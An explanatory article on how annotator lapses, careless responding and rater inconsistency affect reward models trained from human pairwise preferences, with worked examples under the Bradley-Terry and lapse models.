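# Annotator Lapses and Inattention in Learning Rewards from Human Judgments

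## How human choices become a reward, and where a lapse enters

Chatbot developers train their models partly on human judgments. A person reads a prompt and two outputs from a language model, then says which output is better. The developers use many thousands of these choices to learn a score, called the reward, and then train the model to write outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use choices because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, that people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

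Annotators, the people who do the judging, sometimes make those choices without looking. At the end of a long shift, an annotator may click on the left-hand output without reading either, and the click enters the dataset as a label like any other. Psychologists who study the senses call this a lapse, and they had ways of handling it in their own experiments long before anyone trained a chatbot. Survey researchers call the same habit careless responding. In all these fields, the record of a lapse looks ordinary, so researchers have to infer the lapse from the pattern of many answers.

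### From one comparison to a reward

Lambert gives a typical case in *Lecture 8* of the course that goes with the book. The prompt asks for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, two chatbots from early 2025 each write one, and the audience has to say which is better. One such task is a comparison. The developer learns from the answer only that one poem was judged better than the other, and both might be poor.

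The usual route from such answers to a score is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every output has a reward, a single number, and that an output's chance of winning depends only on the difference between its reward and its rival's. Call that difference the reward gap, d. The probability that a person chooses the better output is then

1 / (1 + exp(-d))

which comes to 50% at a gap of 0, 73% at a gap of 1, 95% at 3 and 99.3% at 5. Since only the gap enters, adding ten to every reward changes nothing, and a reward of 7 has no meaning until one knows what the other outputs got.

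Maximum likelihood uses the formula to find the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose 100 people compare the two goldfish poems and 73 prefer the first. The reward gap d that best fits this split is ln(73/27), or about 1. If all 100 had preferred the first, no finite gap would fit best, because every increase in d makes unanimity a little more probable.

Real datasets seldom hold 100 answers for one pair, and often they hold only one, so developers train a reward model instead of estimating a separate number for each poem. Lambert describes this model as a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into one score. What the model learns from one pair carries over to similar pairs. For each comparison, training adjusts the model to lower the loss log(1 + exp(-d)), where d is now the score of the chosen output minus the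 score of the rejected one. If the model already scores the chosen output 5 points higher, the loss is 0.007. If the annotator picked the other output of that same pair, the loss is 5.007 and grows about as fast as the gap between the scores, so one careless click on an obvious pair can affect training quite strongly.

Some interfaces let annotators say how strongly they prefer an output. Lambert mentions an early project that used an 8-point scale, but its developers reduced the answers to a binary choice before training, which discarded any hesitation the scale had recorded.

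Direct preference optimization (DPO), released in May 2023, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Lambert describes its objective as the same one that RLHF pursues. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but it replaces the reward model's score with a constant times the log of a ratio: the output's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the starting model. A careless label therefore affects the language model directly, and there is no separately trained score to inspect.

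### Four sources of a label that looks wrong

A lapse is a judgment that someone makes without attending to the outputs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, a study of how to monitor and pay annotators, turn this into a small model. On each comparison the annotator either attends or does not. An attentive answer follows the true preference probability, and a fair coin decides the rest. The attentiveness η is the probability of attending, and the lapse rate λ is 1 - η. Liu and colleagues hold η the same for every comparison, easy or hard, which is a simplification. With the Bradley-Terry formula for the attentive case, the probability of choosing the better output becomes

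λ/2 + (1 - λ) / (1 + exp(-d))

This is the lapse likelihood. It treats a lapse as a coin flip, so half of all lapses produce the same label as an attentive judgment and go unnoticed. The other half reverse the label, but three different things can produce a label that looks just as wrong.

A close call is a comparison whose true reward gap is near zero. Lambert shows a pair from ChatGPT in which the two completions have almost the same content. Careful readers will disagree about a pair like that without anyone making an error. Close calls are common. Liu and colleagues estimated preference probabilities for four datasets and found that most pairs had no clear winner in three of them (PKU, Helpsteer and Ultra). Skywork was the only one in which most pairs had a clear winner.

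People also differ in taste. One annotator likes a poem that rhymes and another finds rhyme childish, and each would give the same answer again next week. For this reason, Liu and colleagues hold that we cannot be certain that any single label is mistaken. The Bradley-Terry model does not distinguish differences in taste from close calls. If half the people choose each output, d is 0, whether everyone was unsure or two equal camps were each sure of their choice.

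Annotators can also pay attention and still choose wrongly because they lack knowledge. Someone might carefully read two explanations of a drug interaction and pick the more fluent one, which is false. These mistakes probably lean in one direction, since the same fluent text persuades many people, and more labels from similar annotators may only make the false answer look more reliable. Liu and colleagues mention both exhaustion and lack of expertise as reasons for poor labels, but the remedies have little in common, since a break helps a tired annotator but doesn't teach pharmacology.

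A statistical model can also confuse lapses with poor judgment. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, a paper on how people make perceptual decisions, describes both forms of this risk. A model without a lapse term counts guesses as poor judgment, but adding the term can cause the model to count an attentive person's poor judgment as lapses.

### Why the ceiling matters

Lapses differ from most of these other errors in what happens as the comparisons get easier. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures the senses, has a standard picture for this. A listener hears two tones and says which was higher. The experimenter repeats the task with small and large differences in pitch, and plots the share of correct answers against the size of the difference. The resulting curve is the psychometric function. Prins and Kingdom (2018), in *Applying the Model-Comparison Approach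 to Test Specific Research Hypotheses in Psychophysical Research*, give its common form, which is (with a prime on one symbol to keep it apart from the λ above)

ψ(x) = γ + (1 - γ - λ′) F(x)

Here x is the strength of the stimulus and F is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The guess rate γ is the lowest value of the psychometric function. With two options it is 50%, because a listener who hears no difference still guesses right half the time. The highest value is 1 - λ′, which is a little below 100% for nearly everyone.

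The psychometric function can also describe preference labels. May and Solomon (2013), in *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function*, derive the curve from an observer who receives a noisy internal signal from each stimulus and picks the stimulus with the larger signal. The curve is then the cumulative distribution of the noise in the difference between the two signals. If that noise is logistic and the signal is the reward, the curve is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Unlike the difference between two tones, which an experimenter sets, the reward gap between two poems isn't known in advance, so both the gaps and the lapses have to be inferred from the same labels.

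Under Bradley-Terry, errors vanish as the gap grows. Lapses stay, because a person who is not looking does no better on an obvious pair than on a subtle one. For λ = 5%, with coin-toss lapses, the two formulas above give these figures:

| Reward gap d | Wrong choices without lapses | Wrong choices with λ = 5% | Share of wrong choices that are lapses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26.9% | 28.0% | 9% |
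| 2 | 11.9% | 13.8% | 18% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 7.0% | 36% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 80% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 2.5% | 99% |

Errors caused by lapses are hard to tell apart from honest errors on hard pairs, but they make up nearly all the errors on easy pairs. A model that lets the probability of choosing the better option approach 100% can only fit the 2.5% of wrong choices on easy pairs by underestimating the reward gap between the options.

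In *The psychometric function I*, Wichmann and Hill (2000) show that a single lapse can greatly change a fitted curve. In their example, an observer does six blocks of 50 trials of a visual detection task. After 49 correct answers in the easiest block, the observer blinks on the last trial and guesses wrong, so the score for that block drops from 100% to 98%. If the curve's ceiling is fixed at 100%, this error lowers the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the ceiling can vary, the fit puts it at 98.6% and the slope hardly changes (1.062). Wichmann and Hill placed the easy block unusually far from the others and acknowledge that the example might look exaggerated, but the same thing happens more generally. When a model gives an error almost no probability, fitting it by likelihood shifts the whole curve to make that error more probable.

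A low ceiling still does not prove inattention. In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021) trained 17 rats to judge whether a stream of clicks, flashes or both was fast or slow. On some trials with both, the flashes ran at a rate that favored neither answer. These trials were as eye-catching as the others, so inattention should have produced as many lapses on them, but the rats lapsed more often. A model in which the rats sometimes tried the other option to learn what reward it brought fitted the data better. Annotators are seldom rewarded for each right answer as the rats were, so this explanation may not transfer. But the shortfall at the top of the curve includes every error that remains however easy the question is, and inattention is only the most likely cause.

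### Two meanings of "lapse rate"

The literature uses "lapse rate" to mean either the share of judgments that people make without paying attention or the share they get wrong however easy the question. The second is the gap between the ceiling on accuracy and 100%. In the simplest case, the two rates differ by a factor of two.

Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, use the first meaning of lapse rate, the share of all trials that are lapses. If 5% of trials are lapses and the answers on them are random guesses between two options, half of those guesses are right and accuracy peaks at 97.5%. Wichmann and Hill use the second meaning, the share of all trials on which a lapse produces a wrong answer. They cap the rate at 0.06, which would allow for inattention on up to 12% of trials under the same guessing. Prins and Kingdom use both meanings in one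 article. They first define the lapse rate as the probability of a wrong answer unrelated to the stimulus, and later as the probability of any answer unrelated to the stimulus. In the later passage they set the rate at 0.02 and place each end of the curve 0.02 from its limit, which would require lapses on 4% of trials if each guess had an even chance of being right.

It is easy to mistake an error rate for a lapse rate in real data. Witton and colleagues report that 350 schoolchildren got 19% of easy catch trials wrong, and they compare this with lapse rates of about 5% in trained adults. In their simulations, though, a lapse gives the right answer half the time. By that rule, 19% wrong answers would mean that the children were not attending on about 38% of trials, assuming they could hear the easy differences when they listened.

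Two symbols keep the quantities apart. The lapse rate λ is the share of judgments without attention. The flip rate ε is the probability that a label is the reverse of what an attentive judgment would have given. When lapses are fair coin tosses,

ε = λ/2

so λ = 5% means ε = 2.5%. Someone who reads a lapse rate of 5% as a flip rate will correct for twice as many reversed labels as there are.

The conversion ε = λ/2 assumes that an inattentive annotator is equally likely to click either side. Suppose λ is 10% and the inattentive annotator clicks left four times in five. On easy pairs, 8% of labels flip when the better output is on the right, and 2% flip when it is on the left. Pisupati and colleagues reverse this arithmetic in their inattention model, taking the share of unattended trials from the sum of the two error rates and the bias from their ratio. *Adaptive stimulus selection for multi-alternative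 psychometric functions with lapses* (Bak and Pillow, 2018) likewise allows lapses to follow any distribution over the options, provided it doesn't depend on the stimulus. If the software shuffles the two sides at random, the flip rate on these easy pairs averages 5%, so ε = λ/2 holds for the dataset as a whole but not for each arrangement.

Shuffling does not help when annotators habitually pick by some feature of the output. An annotator who glances at the screen and clicks the longer output is barely paying attention, but the choice still depends on the outputs. Suppose the longer output is better in 70% of clear-cut pairs. The average flip rate is then only 0.3λ, but all the flips fall on pairs where the longer output is worse, and ε equals λ on those pairs. The reward model therefore learns to reward length. Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases of preference data, along with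 prefix bias, in which the opening of an output sways the choice too much. Attentive people can have both biases, so it is hard to tell when carelessness is the cause.

The conversion also fails when an annotator knows the answer but hits the wrong button. This kind of slip always flips the label, so it counts in full toward ε.

When collecting comparisons to learn a reward, the first step is to find out how common careless judging is and how it affects the reward. Planted checks, repeated questions and response times can then catch some of the careless judgments. The fitting has to account for the rest, through an estimated lapse rate or a robust loss (a training loss that limits the harm from wrong labels). The last step is to test whether the correction made any difference to the trained model.

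## What careless judging looks like and how common it is

Under the lapse likelihood, an inattentive annotator picks either output with equal probability. Annotators who stop reading also have other habits, which produce different patterns in the data. The table covers annotators who follow one habit throughout, on pairs where one output is clearly better. It assumes that the software randomly chooses which output goes on which side each time a pair appears, and that the longer output is better in 70% of pairs.

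| Habit | Picks the left side | Picks the better output | Picks the same output when the pair comes back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always clicking left | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always taking the longer output | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Copying an AI tool's answer | about 50% | as often as the tool does | usually |
| Picking the worse output on purpose | 50% | almost never | nearly always |

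### Habits and the traces they leave

Some annotators choose at random, regardless of what is on the screen. A single random label can look like a careful one, but over a hundred easy pairs such an annotator agrees with attentive colleagues only about half the time. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the news site 404 Media, quotes a contractor for several AI companies who admits to choosing at random without looking at the results. At other times the same contractor picked the worst output on purpose, to sabotage the training. Sabotage is not a lapse, since the annotator has to read both outputs to find the worse one. It also does more damage per label, because it reverses every label, while random choice reverses only about half.

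Some careless people follow a pattern instead. *Using heterogeneous sources of data and interpretability of prediction models*, a study of careless survey respondents, distinguishes people who answer at random, people who favor the middle of the scale and people who repeat a fixed sequence such as 1, 2, 1, 2. Annotators comparing two options can also repeat a fixed sequence, but they can favor the middle only if the interface offers a "tie" button. An annotator who always clicks left is easy to find by counting left clicks, but one who alternates left and right has a normal share of them. Alternation can be detected from the number of consecutive clicks on the same side. When the software shuffles the sides, these runs average about two clicks for an attentive person and are always one click long for someone who strictly alternates.

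Annotators who choose by a superficial cue, such as length, are harder to catch. They give the same answer when shown a pair again, agree with colleagues who have the same habit, and do better than chance on easy pairs. The habit is visible in pairs where the longer output is clearly worse. A careful reader who likes detail will make similar choices on most pairs, but should reject the longer output when it is plainly false.

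Tired annotators may also start repeating one label. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labeled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate, in a training batch and then seven batches of about 500. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The rise was clear for two students and weak for the third. Runs of five or more also became more common from the fifth batch on, mostly for the same two students. Agreement among the three fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

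This is consistent with fatigue, but the evidence is weak. If labels in the dataset's final proportions were shuffled, runs of the same label would average about 1.6, and the observed averages are only slightly above or below that. A student who began using "neutral" more often would also produce longer runs without being less attentive. The students did speed up, from a median of about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but most of that happened while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most steeply after their speed had leveled off.

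The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labeled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled it within a minute and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the growing delays with university deadlines. But the high early agreement may reflect conversation between the students, since a quarter of the tweets got all three labels within a minute, which suggests that they sometimes worked side by side. In that case, the early agreement would be a poor baseline for measuring a decline.

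The newest form of careless judging is letting an AI tool do the work. In September 2026, Cox reported that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several of them for using AI in work meant to improve OpenAI's models. One contractor who admitted using AI showed what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI. Mercor said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it confirms has done it. Nobody has published figures on how common the practice is. One contractor said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, and some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors.

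Reviewers who look for AI use watch for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Their instructions, in an internal document, are to judge the overall pattern and not to rely on AI detectors, which are described there as unreliable. When annotators only choose between outputs and write nothing, reviewers have no wording or punctuation to examine and can check only speed. Agreement between annotators doesn't help either, because people who use the same tool will agree with each other more than independent readers would. A judgment delegated to AI is a lapse in the sense that the annotator did not attend to the outputs. But the label still depends on the outputs through the tool's preferences, so the part of the lapse likelihood that treats a lapse as a coin toss describes it badly.

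### What survey researchers count

Survey researchers have measured careless responding for decades, and their estimates of how common it is vary widely. Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, found published figures from 3% to 46% of respondents, and usually 8% to 12% in ordinary research samples. Ward and Meade (2023), in their review *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data*, consider online surveys particularly prone to the problem.

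Part of this variation is real, since people answer less carefully when a questionnaire is long, when participation is compulsory and when nobody is watching. But much of it comes from the method of detection, as Ertuna and colleagues found in their own data. They gave 1,112 Turkish education students a paper questionnaire on sustainable development, with one item that told them to mark "Neutral", and 126 students (11.3%) marked something else. When they also flagged students with very long runs of identical answers and students whose answers to odd- and even-numbered items did not match, the total rose to 155 (13.9%). They mention another study of Turkish students in which a test for contradictory answers flagged as many as 20%, while asking students about their own attention was largely ineffective.

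Each method misses some careless respondents. As Ertuna and colleagues acknowledge, a student who marks the middle of the scale for every item passes a check whose right answer is "Neutral". Their two extra flags each use a cutoff two standard deviations above the sample's average. At most a fifth of any group can be that far above its average, so neither flag could mark 30% of respondents as careless, even if 30% were.

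The polling company Gallup tested 20 possible flags for careless respondents on six opt-in survey panels. It concluded that researchers do not agree on how strictly to screen out these respondents, and that removing them made only a marginal difference to data quality. Asking people beforehand to commit to paying attention did not significantly reduce carelessness.

None of these percentages can be used directly as a lapse rate, because they are percentages of people, while λ is a percentage of judgments. Suppose 10% of annotators lapse on half of their comparisons and the others never lapse. Then λ is 5%. A single check would catch only about half of the careless annotators, so a survey researcher would report that 5% of people were careless, which happens to equal λ. If the same 10% lapsed on a fifth of their comparisons, λ would be 2%. A single check would also flag about 2% of people,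 but ten checks would catch nearly all of the careless annotators and flag almost 9%.

### Carelessness that leans one way

Ertuna and colleagues argue that careless answers often lean in one direction instead of being random. Of the 126 students who failed the check, 122 marked "Agree" or "Strongly Agree" and four disagreed. Most seem to have agreed with whatever was printed. Anyone who marked "Neutral" throughout would have passed the check, but that does not explain why so few of the others disagreed.

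The habit did the most harm to the six reverse-coded items, where agreement means low awareness of sustainable development, so someone who agrees with everything contradicts themselves. The researchers removed the 126 students and recalculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the answers within a group of items fit together. Alpha rose in both sections that contain reverse-coded items, from 0.70 to 0.77 for economy and from 0.78 to 0.84 for environment. It stayed at 0.84 in the society section, which has no reverse-coded items.

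The researchers also fitted one statistical model to the attentive and careless students together. The model could use the same item weights for both groups, but it fitted clearly worse when it also assumed the same baseline level of agreement. So the careless students had shifted their answers as a group, which random marking around the same average would not produce.

Although the bias was strong on particular items, it hardly changed the overall results. Average total scores were almost the same with and without the careless students. Excluding them raised the correlation with a scale of social responsibility only from 0.35 to 0.38, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the broader definition of carelessness, the correlation did not rise.

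Comparisons have no "agree" option, so the closest equivalent to agreeing with every statement is making a default choice. Shuffling the sides keeps a habit of clicking left from consistently favoring one kind of output, but careless annotators who default to the longer or more confident output may all share the same bias.

### Inconsistent ratings and the 18.6% figure

People can also read everything and still have no opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that developers confuse such answers with preferences. They sort responses into four classes:

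- A non-attitude comes from someone who has no preference but has to enter something. They would exclude it or give it less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that a person puts together on the spot from whatever stands out, so different wording may reverse it. They would improve the way the question is asked.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure of the task, such as confusion, not reading, or different ideas of what "helpful" means. They would repair the task or screen the annotators.
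- A genuine preference holds steady over time and across wordings, and this is what they would train on.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often people contradict themselves in two datasets of ratings. In PRISM, people score chatbots' replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a person. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent.

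The PRISM figure is hard to interpret. Both the prompt and the reply were the same in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the rest, the person was scoring a different reply and may have had good reason to give it a different score. An appendix applies the same similarity cutoff to a much larger pool of PRISM pairs and reports 55% inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

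Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 65 pairs to 44 in which the reply also came from the same model, and classified them by hand. They counted 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement artifacts and one genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that only repeated the prompt, and the researchers suspect this person had not read it the first time.

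The classification does not let us determine how many of the 44 were lapses, because someone who has no opinion about a greeting and someone who never looked at it can leave the same scores. The researchers called a case a non-attitude largely because the content gave no basis for a preference, so it is not surprising that all 18 cases with generic content ended up in that class.

PluriHarms allows a rough estimate of how common inattention was. It includes three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent. One pair consists of harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Both prompts averaged 6 out of 100, but 5% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. If a lapse is a random click on the scale, it would land more than 30 points from a score of 6 about 64% of the time. Either of the two ratings could be the lapse, so the 5% implies that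 about 4% of ratings were lapses. This estimate rests on five people and misses any careless rater who always clicks near the bottom of the scale.

On a second pair, about overriding the safety systems of a nuclear reactor, 24% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. A 4% lapse rate would explain only about four of those 24 percentage points. Random clicks would also not favor one wording, yet the first averaged 80 and the second 65. Most of the inconsistency on this pair must have some other cause, such as the wording. This supports Ghafouri and colleagues' argument that their raters were not simply inattentive. They point out that the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and vary with content and phrasing.

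The attention checks support that reply less well. Li and colleagues had already excluded eight of 108 participants for failing at least one of three checks, which probably removed the worst raters. But a person who lapses on one prompt in twenty will still pass all three checks at least 86% of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. They used a different measure of inconsistency for this analysis. For each person and each theme, such as self-harm, they divided the variance of the person's scores within the theme by the variance in random sets of the same person's scores. They then split the raters at the median. In a simulation, they repeatedly drew panels of five raters, counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful", and compared the majority verdicts of panels drawn from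 the more consistent half with those of panels drawn from everyone.

Verdicts changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 (7.3%) when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure appears to be the sum of the two. If so, removing the less consistent half of the raters changed about one verdict in nine.

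It also isn't clear that the removed half was careless. Someone who clicks at random gets a ratio of about 1, because the theme makes no difference to their scores. But a careful reader who sees large differences between mild and severe prompts on the same theme might get the same ratio. The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that inconsistency makes verdicts more permissive. The scale could partly explain the difference, since a strict rater who gives every self-harm prompt close to 100 has little room to vary.

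Keeping the stricter half will naturally change some verdicts to "harmful", especially in this dataset, because Li and colleagues sought out borderline cases. They aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the three middle levels of an 11-level harm scale. The result shows that choosing whom to keep can change the labels on close cases. It does not show that the discarded ratings were lapses or that the remaining verdicts were better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

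### Working conditions and the state of the annotator

Some carelessness comes from working conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews, gives median pay of $15 an hour. Among workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt the estimate was often too short to do the task accurately. In addition, 87% said they regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The union campaigns for these workers, and its report records what they said about their jobs, not how accurate their labels were. Still, an annotator with too little time to read two long outputs has a reason to skim them or judge by length. The Setswana students showed no link between speed and agreement, but they could spread their work over weeks.

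Poor conditions might also change what attentive people prefer. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that annotators under lasting strain may come to reward different outputs, perhaps shifting in the same direction if they work under the same conditions. In their model, the reward gap d depends on the annotator's state, and the dataset records the average of the resulting choices.

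A small example shows why more labels would not help. Suppose rested annotators split evenly on a pair of outputs, so that d is 0, while strained annotators prefer the more soothing output by a gap of 1. If half of the judgments come from strained annotators, the other output wins 38% of the time instead of 50%. More labels collected under the same conditions would only estimate the 38% more precisely. A lapse term would not correct the bias either, since everyone in the example is reading the outputs.

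Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, with less from people who compare chatbot outputs. Strain might carry over when workers move between the two kinds of task, or the comparisons themselves might be distressing. They propose five testable predictions and a pilot study that would check publicly available models for signs such as unusually quick and strong emotional validation. Testing some of the predictions requires data that only the companies hold. Public datasets often have timestamps, but they rarely record how long an annotator had been working or what they had read earlier in the day.

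## What ignoring lapses does to the fitted reward

Suppose annotators lapse on one judgment in ten and the developer fits a plain Bradley-Terry model. If annotators choose between the two outputs with equal probability when they lapse, we can calculate the error in the fitted reward from the lapse likelihood. The error depends on whether each pair of outputs gets its own estimate or all pairs share one reward function.

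### Large gaps shrink most

Take two outputs with a true reward gap of 4, and suppose so many people compare them that sampling error doesn't matter. An attentive person picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(-4)) = 0.982. With λ = 0.1, nine judgments in ten follow that probability and the rest are coin tosses, so the better output wins with probability

0.05 + 0.9 × 0.982 = 0.934

The worse output gets the other 6.6%, so the gap that plain Bradley-Terry fits is the log of the odds, ln(0.934/0.066) = 2.65. The same steps give the other rows:

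| True gap | Better output wins, attentive annotators | Better output wins, λ = 0.1 | Fitted gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 93.4% | 2.65 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 94.97% | 2.94 |

Since the better output never wins more than 95% of the time, no fitted gap can exceed ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. For a lapse rate λ, the maximum is ln((2 - λ)/λ), which is 3.66 for λ = 5% and 2.20 for λ = 20%. Very small gaps shrink proportionally less, to about 1 - λ times their true size.

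A larger true gap still gives a larger fitted gap, so pairs fitted separately stay in the right order. But with λ = 0.1, true gaps of 4 and 8 give fitted gaps that differ by only 0.29. Separating the two winning percentages by two standard errors then takes about 1,700 votes on each pair, compared with about 230 without lapses.

Large reward gaps shrink most because the log odds are very steep near 100%. Near an even split, a drop of five percentage points changes the gap by about 0.2, but near 100% it reduces a gap of 8 to 2.94. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) analyzes this sensitivity when a preference between two outputs is inferred from their comparisons with a third. Suppose attentive people prefer one good answer to a poor one 99.9% of the time, and another good answer to the same poor one 99% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry,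 this implies that the first good answer would beat the second 91% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the two observed percentages become 94.9% and 94.1%, and the inferred preference falls to 54%.

### Scores that have to add up

A reward model gives each output one score, so the gap between the highest and lowest of three outputs must equal the sum of the two smaller gaps. Compressed gaps break this rule. Suppose outputs A, M and C have true rewards of 8, 4 and 0, and λ = 0.1. Fitting each pair separately gives gaps of 2.65 between A and M, 2.65 between M and C, and 2.94 between A and C. The first two sum to 5.29, so no three scores can match all three gaps. If annotators compare the pairs equally often, the best fit puts A 2.16 above M and M 2.16 above C, which makes the gap between A and C 4.32.

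Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove the general form of this compromise. Bradley-Terry training fits the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair appears in the data. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another. The fitted reward therefore depends on which comparisons the developer requested. The fit puts A 5.29 above C if nobody compares them directly, but only about 2.94 above if nearly all comparisons are between them.

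This can put outputs in the wrong order even when lapses are purely random. Suppose there is also an output B with a true reward of 7. Annotators compare A only with C, and they compare M with both B and C. A's fitted lead over C is 2.94. B's lead over M is 2.28 and M's lead over C is 2.65, so B ends up 4.93 above C and well above A, although A is truly better. This happens because compression shrinks one large gap more than it shrinks two moderate gaps in a row. The example is contrived, since most datasets link outputs mainly through features that the reward model has learned to recognize, rather than through chains like this. Random lapses can be much less harmful in those datasets.

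### Direction and scale

The simplest shared reward is a weighted sum of features, such as accuracy and politeness. The weights have a direction, meaning their proportions to one another, and a scale. Doubling every weight changes the scale but not the rankings.

Coin-toss lapses do not change the direction of the fitted reward if the feature differences between outputs follow a Gaussian distribution. Eftekhari, Banerjee and Ritov (2019), in *Inference In High-dimensional Single-Index Models Under Symmetric Designs*, trace this result to Brillinger (1982) and credit Li and Duan (1989) with a version for the wider class of elliptically symmetric distributions. In all of these distributions, among pairs with the same true reward gap, the average difference in any feature is proportional to that gap.

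In a Bradley-Terry fit, the errors (the observed choice probabilities minus the predicted ones) are uncorrelated with every feature. If the weights point in the true direction, with an unknown scale c, then the observed and predicted probabilities of each choice depend only on the true gap, and so does the error. By the proportionality property, errors that are uncorrelated with the gap are then uncorrelated with every feature. This leaves one equation, which the right value of c satisfies. The argument doesn't require the true choice curve to be logistic, so the curve may include lapses.

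If λ = 0.1 and the true gaps have a standard deviation of 2, c is about 0.79, so every weight is about a fifth too small. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual percentages, is also worse. At a true gap of 1, the fit predicts that the better output wins 69% of the time, but it actually wins 71%. At a gap of 8, the fit predicts 99.8%, but the actual rate is 95%.

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) give a similar short proof and some simulations in *Estimation of the Directions for Unknown Parameters in Semiparametric Models*. In one simulation, they fitted an ordinary probit regression to data whose noise had far more extreme values than the model allows for. With 500 observations and three uncorrelated Gaussian features, the cosine of the angle between the fitted and true weights still averaged 0.99, where 1 means their directions are identical.

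An error in the reward's scale may do no harm. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that if the developer fixes how far the trained model may move from the starting model, multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't change the best policy. If the developer instead fixes the penalty for moving, a reward scaled too small would change the model less than a correctly scaled one.

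Text features are often far from Gaussian, though. For example, an output either refuses a request or doesn't. Long and Servedio (2010) give a counterexample for such data, which *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) takes as its starting point. A weighted sum of features can classify Long and Servedio's dataset perfectly, but if random flips affect any fixed share of the labels, however small, fitting with the logistic loss or a similar one does no better than guessing.

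The same paper also gives a reason why lapses may not change which output a model favors. If attentive people choose an output with probability p, then after random flips at a rate ε below one half, the probability is ε + (1 - 2ε)p, which is above one half exactly when p is. A model flexible enough to learn any probability for any pair will therefore favor the output that attentive people prefer. Large language models are very flexible, but a reward model has to express each preference as a difference between two scores, so this guarantee does not fully apply to it.

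In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion) on 160,800 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, after randomly reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels. The average score difference between chosen and rejected outputs had halved by a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. If annotators choose at random when they lapse, these flip rates correspond to lapse rates of 33% and 65%, on top of any errors already in the dataset.

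Under the compression formula, every reward gap shrinks to at most 1 - 2ε of its original size, where ε is the flip rate, so each gap should halve at a flip rate of 25% or below. DeBERTa's results fit this prediction but Gemma's don't, so something about how Gemma was trained must also matter.

DeBERTa's accuracy on held-out comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points at ε = 10% and 4.5 points at ε = 30%. But the models trained on corrupted labels disagreed with a model trained on the original labels about which response was better on 11% and 20% of test pairs. Some of those reversals probably come from the randomness of training, since two models trained on the same clean labels would also sometimes disagree.

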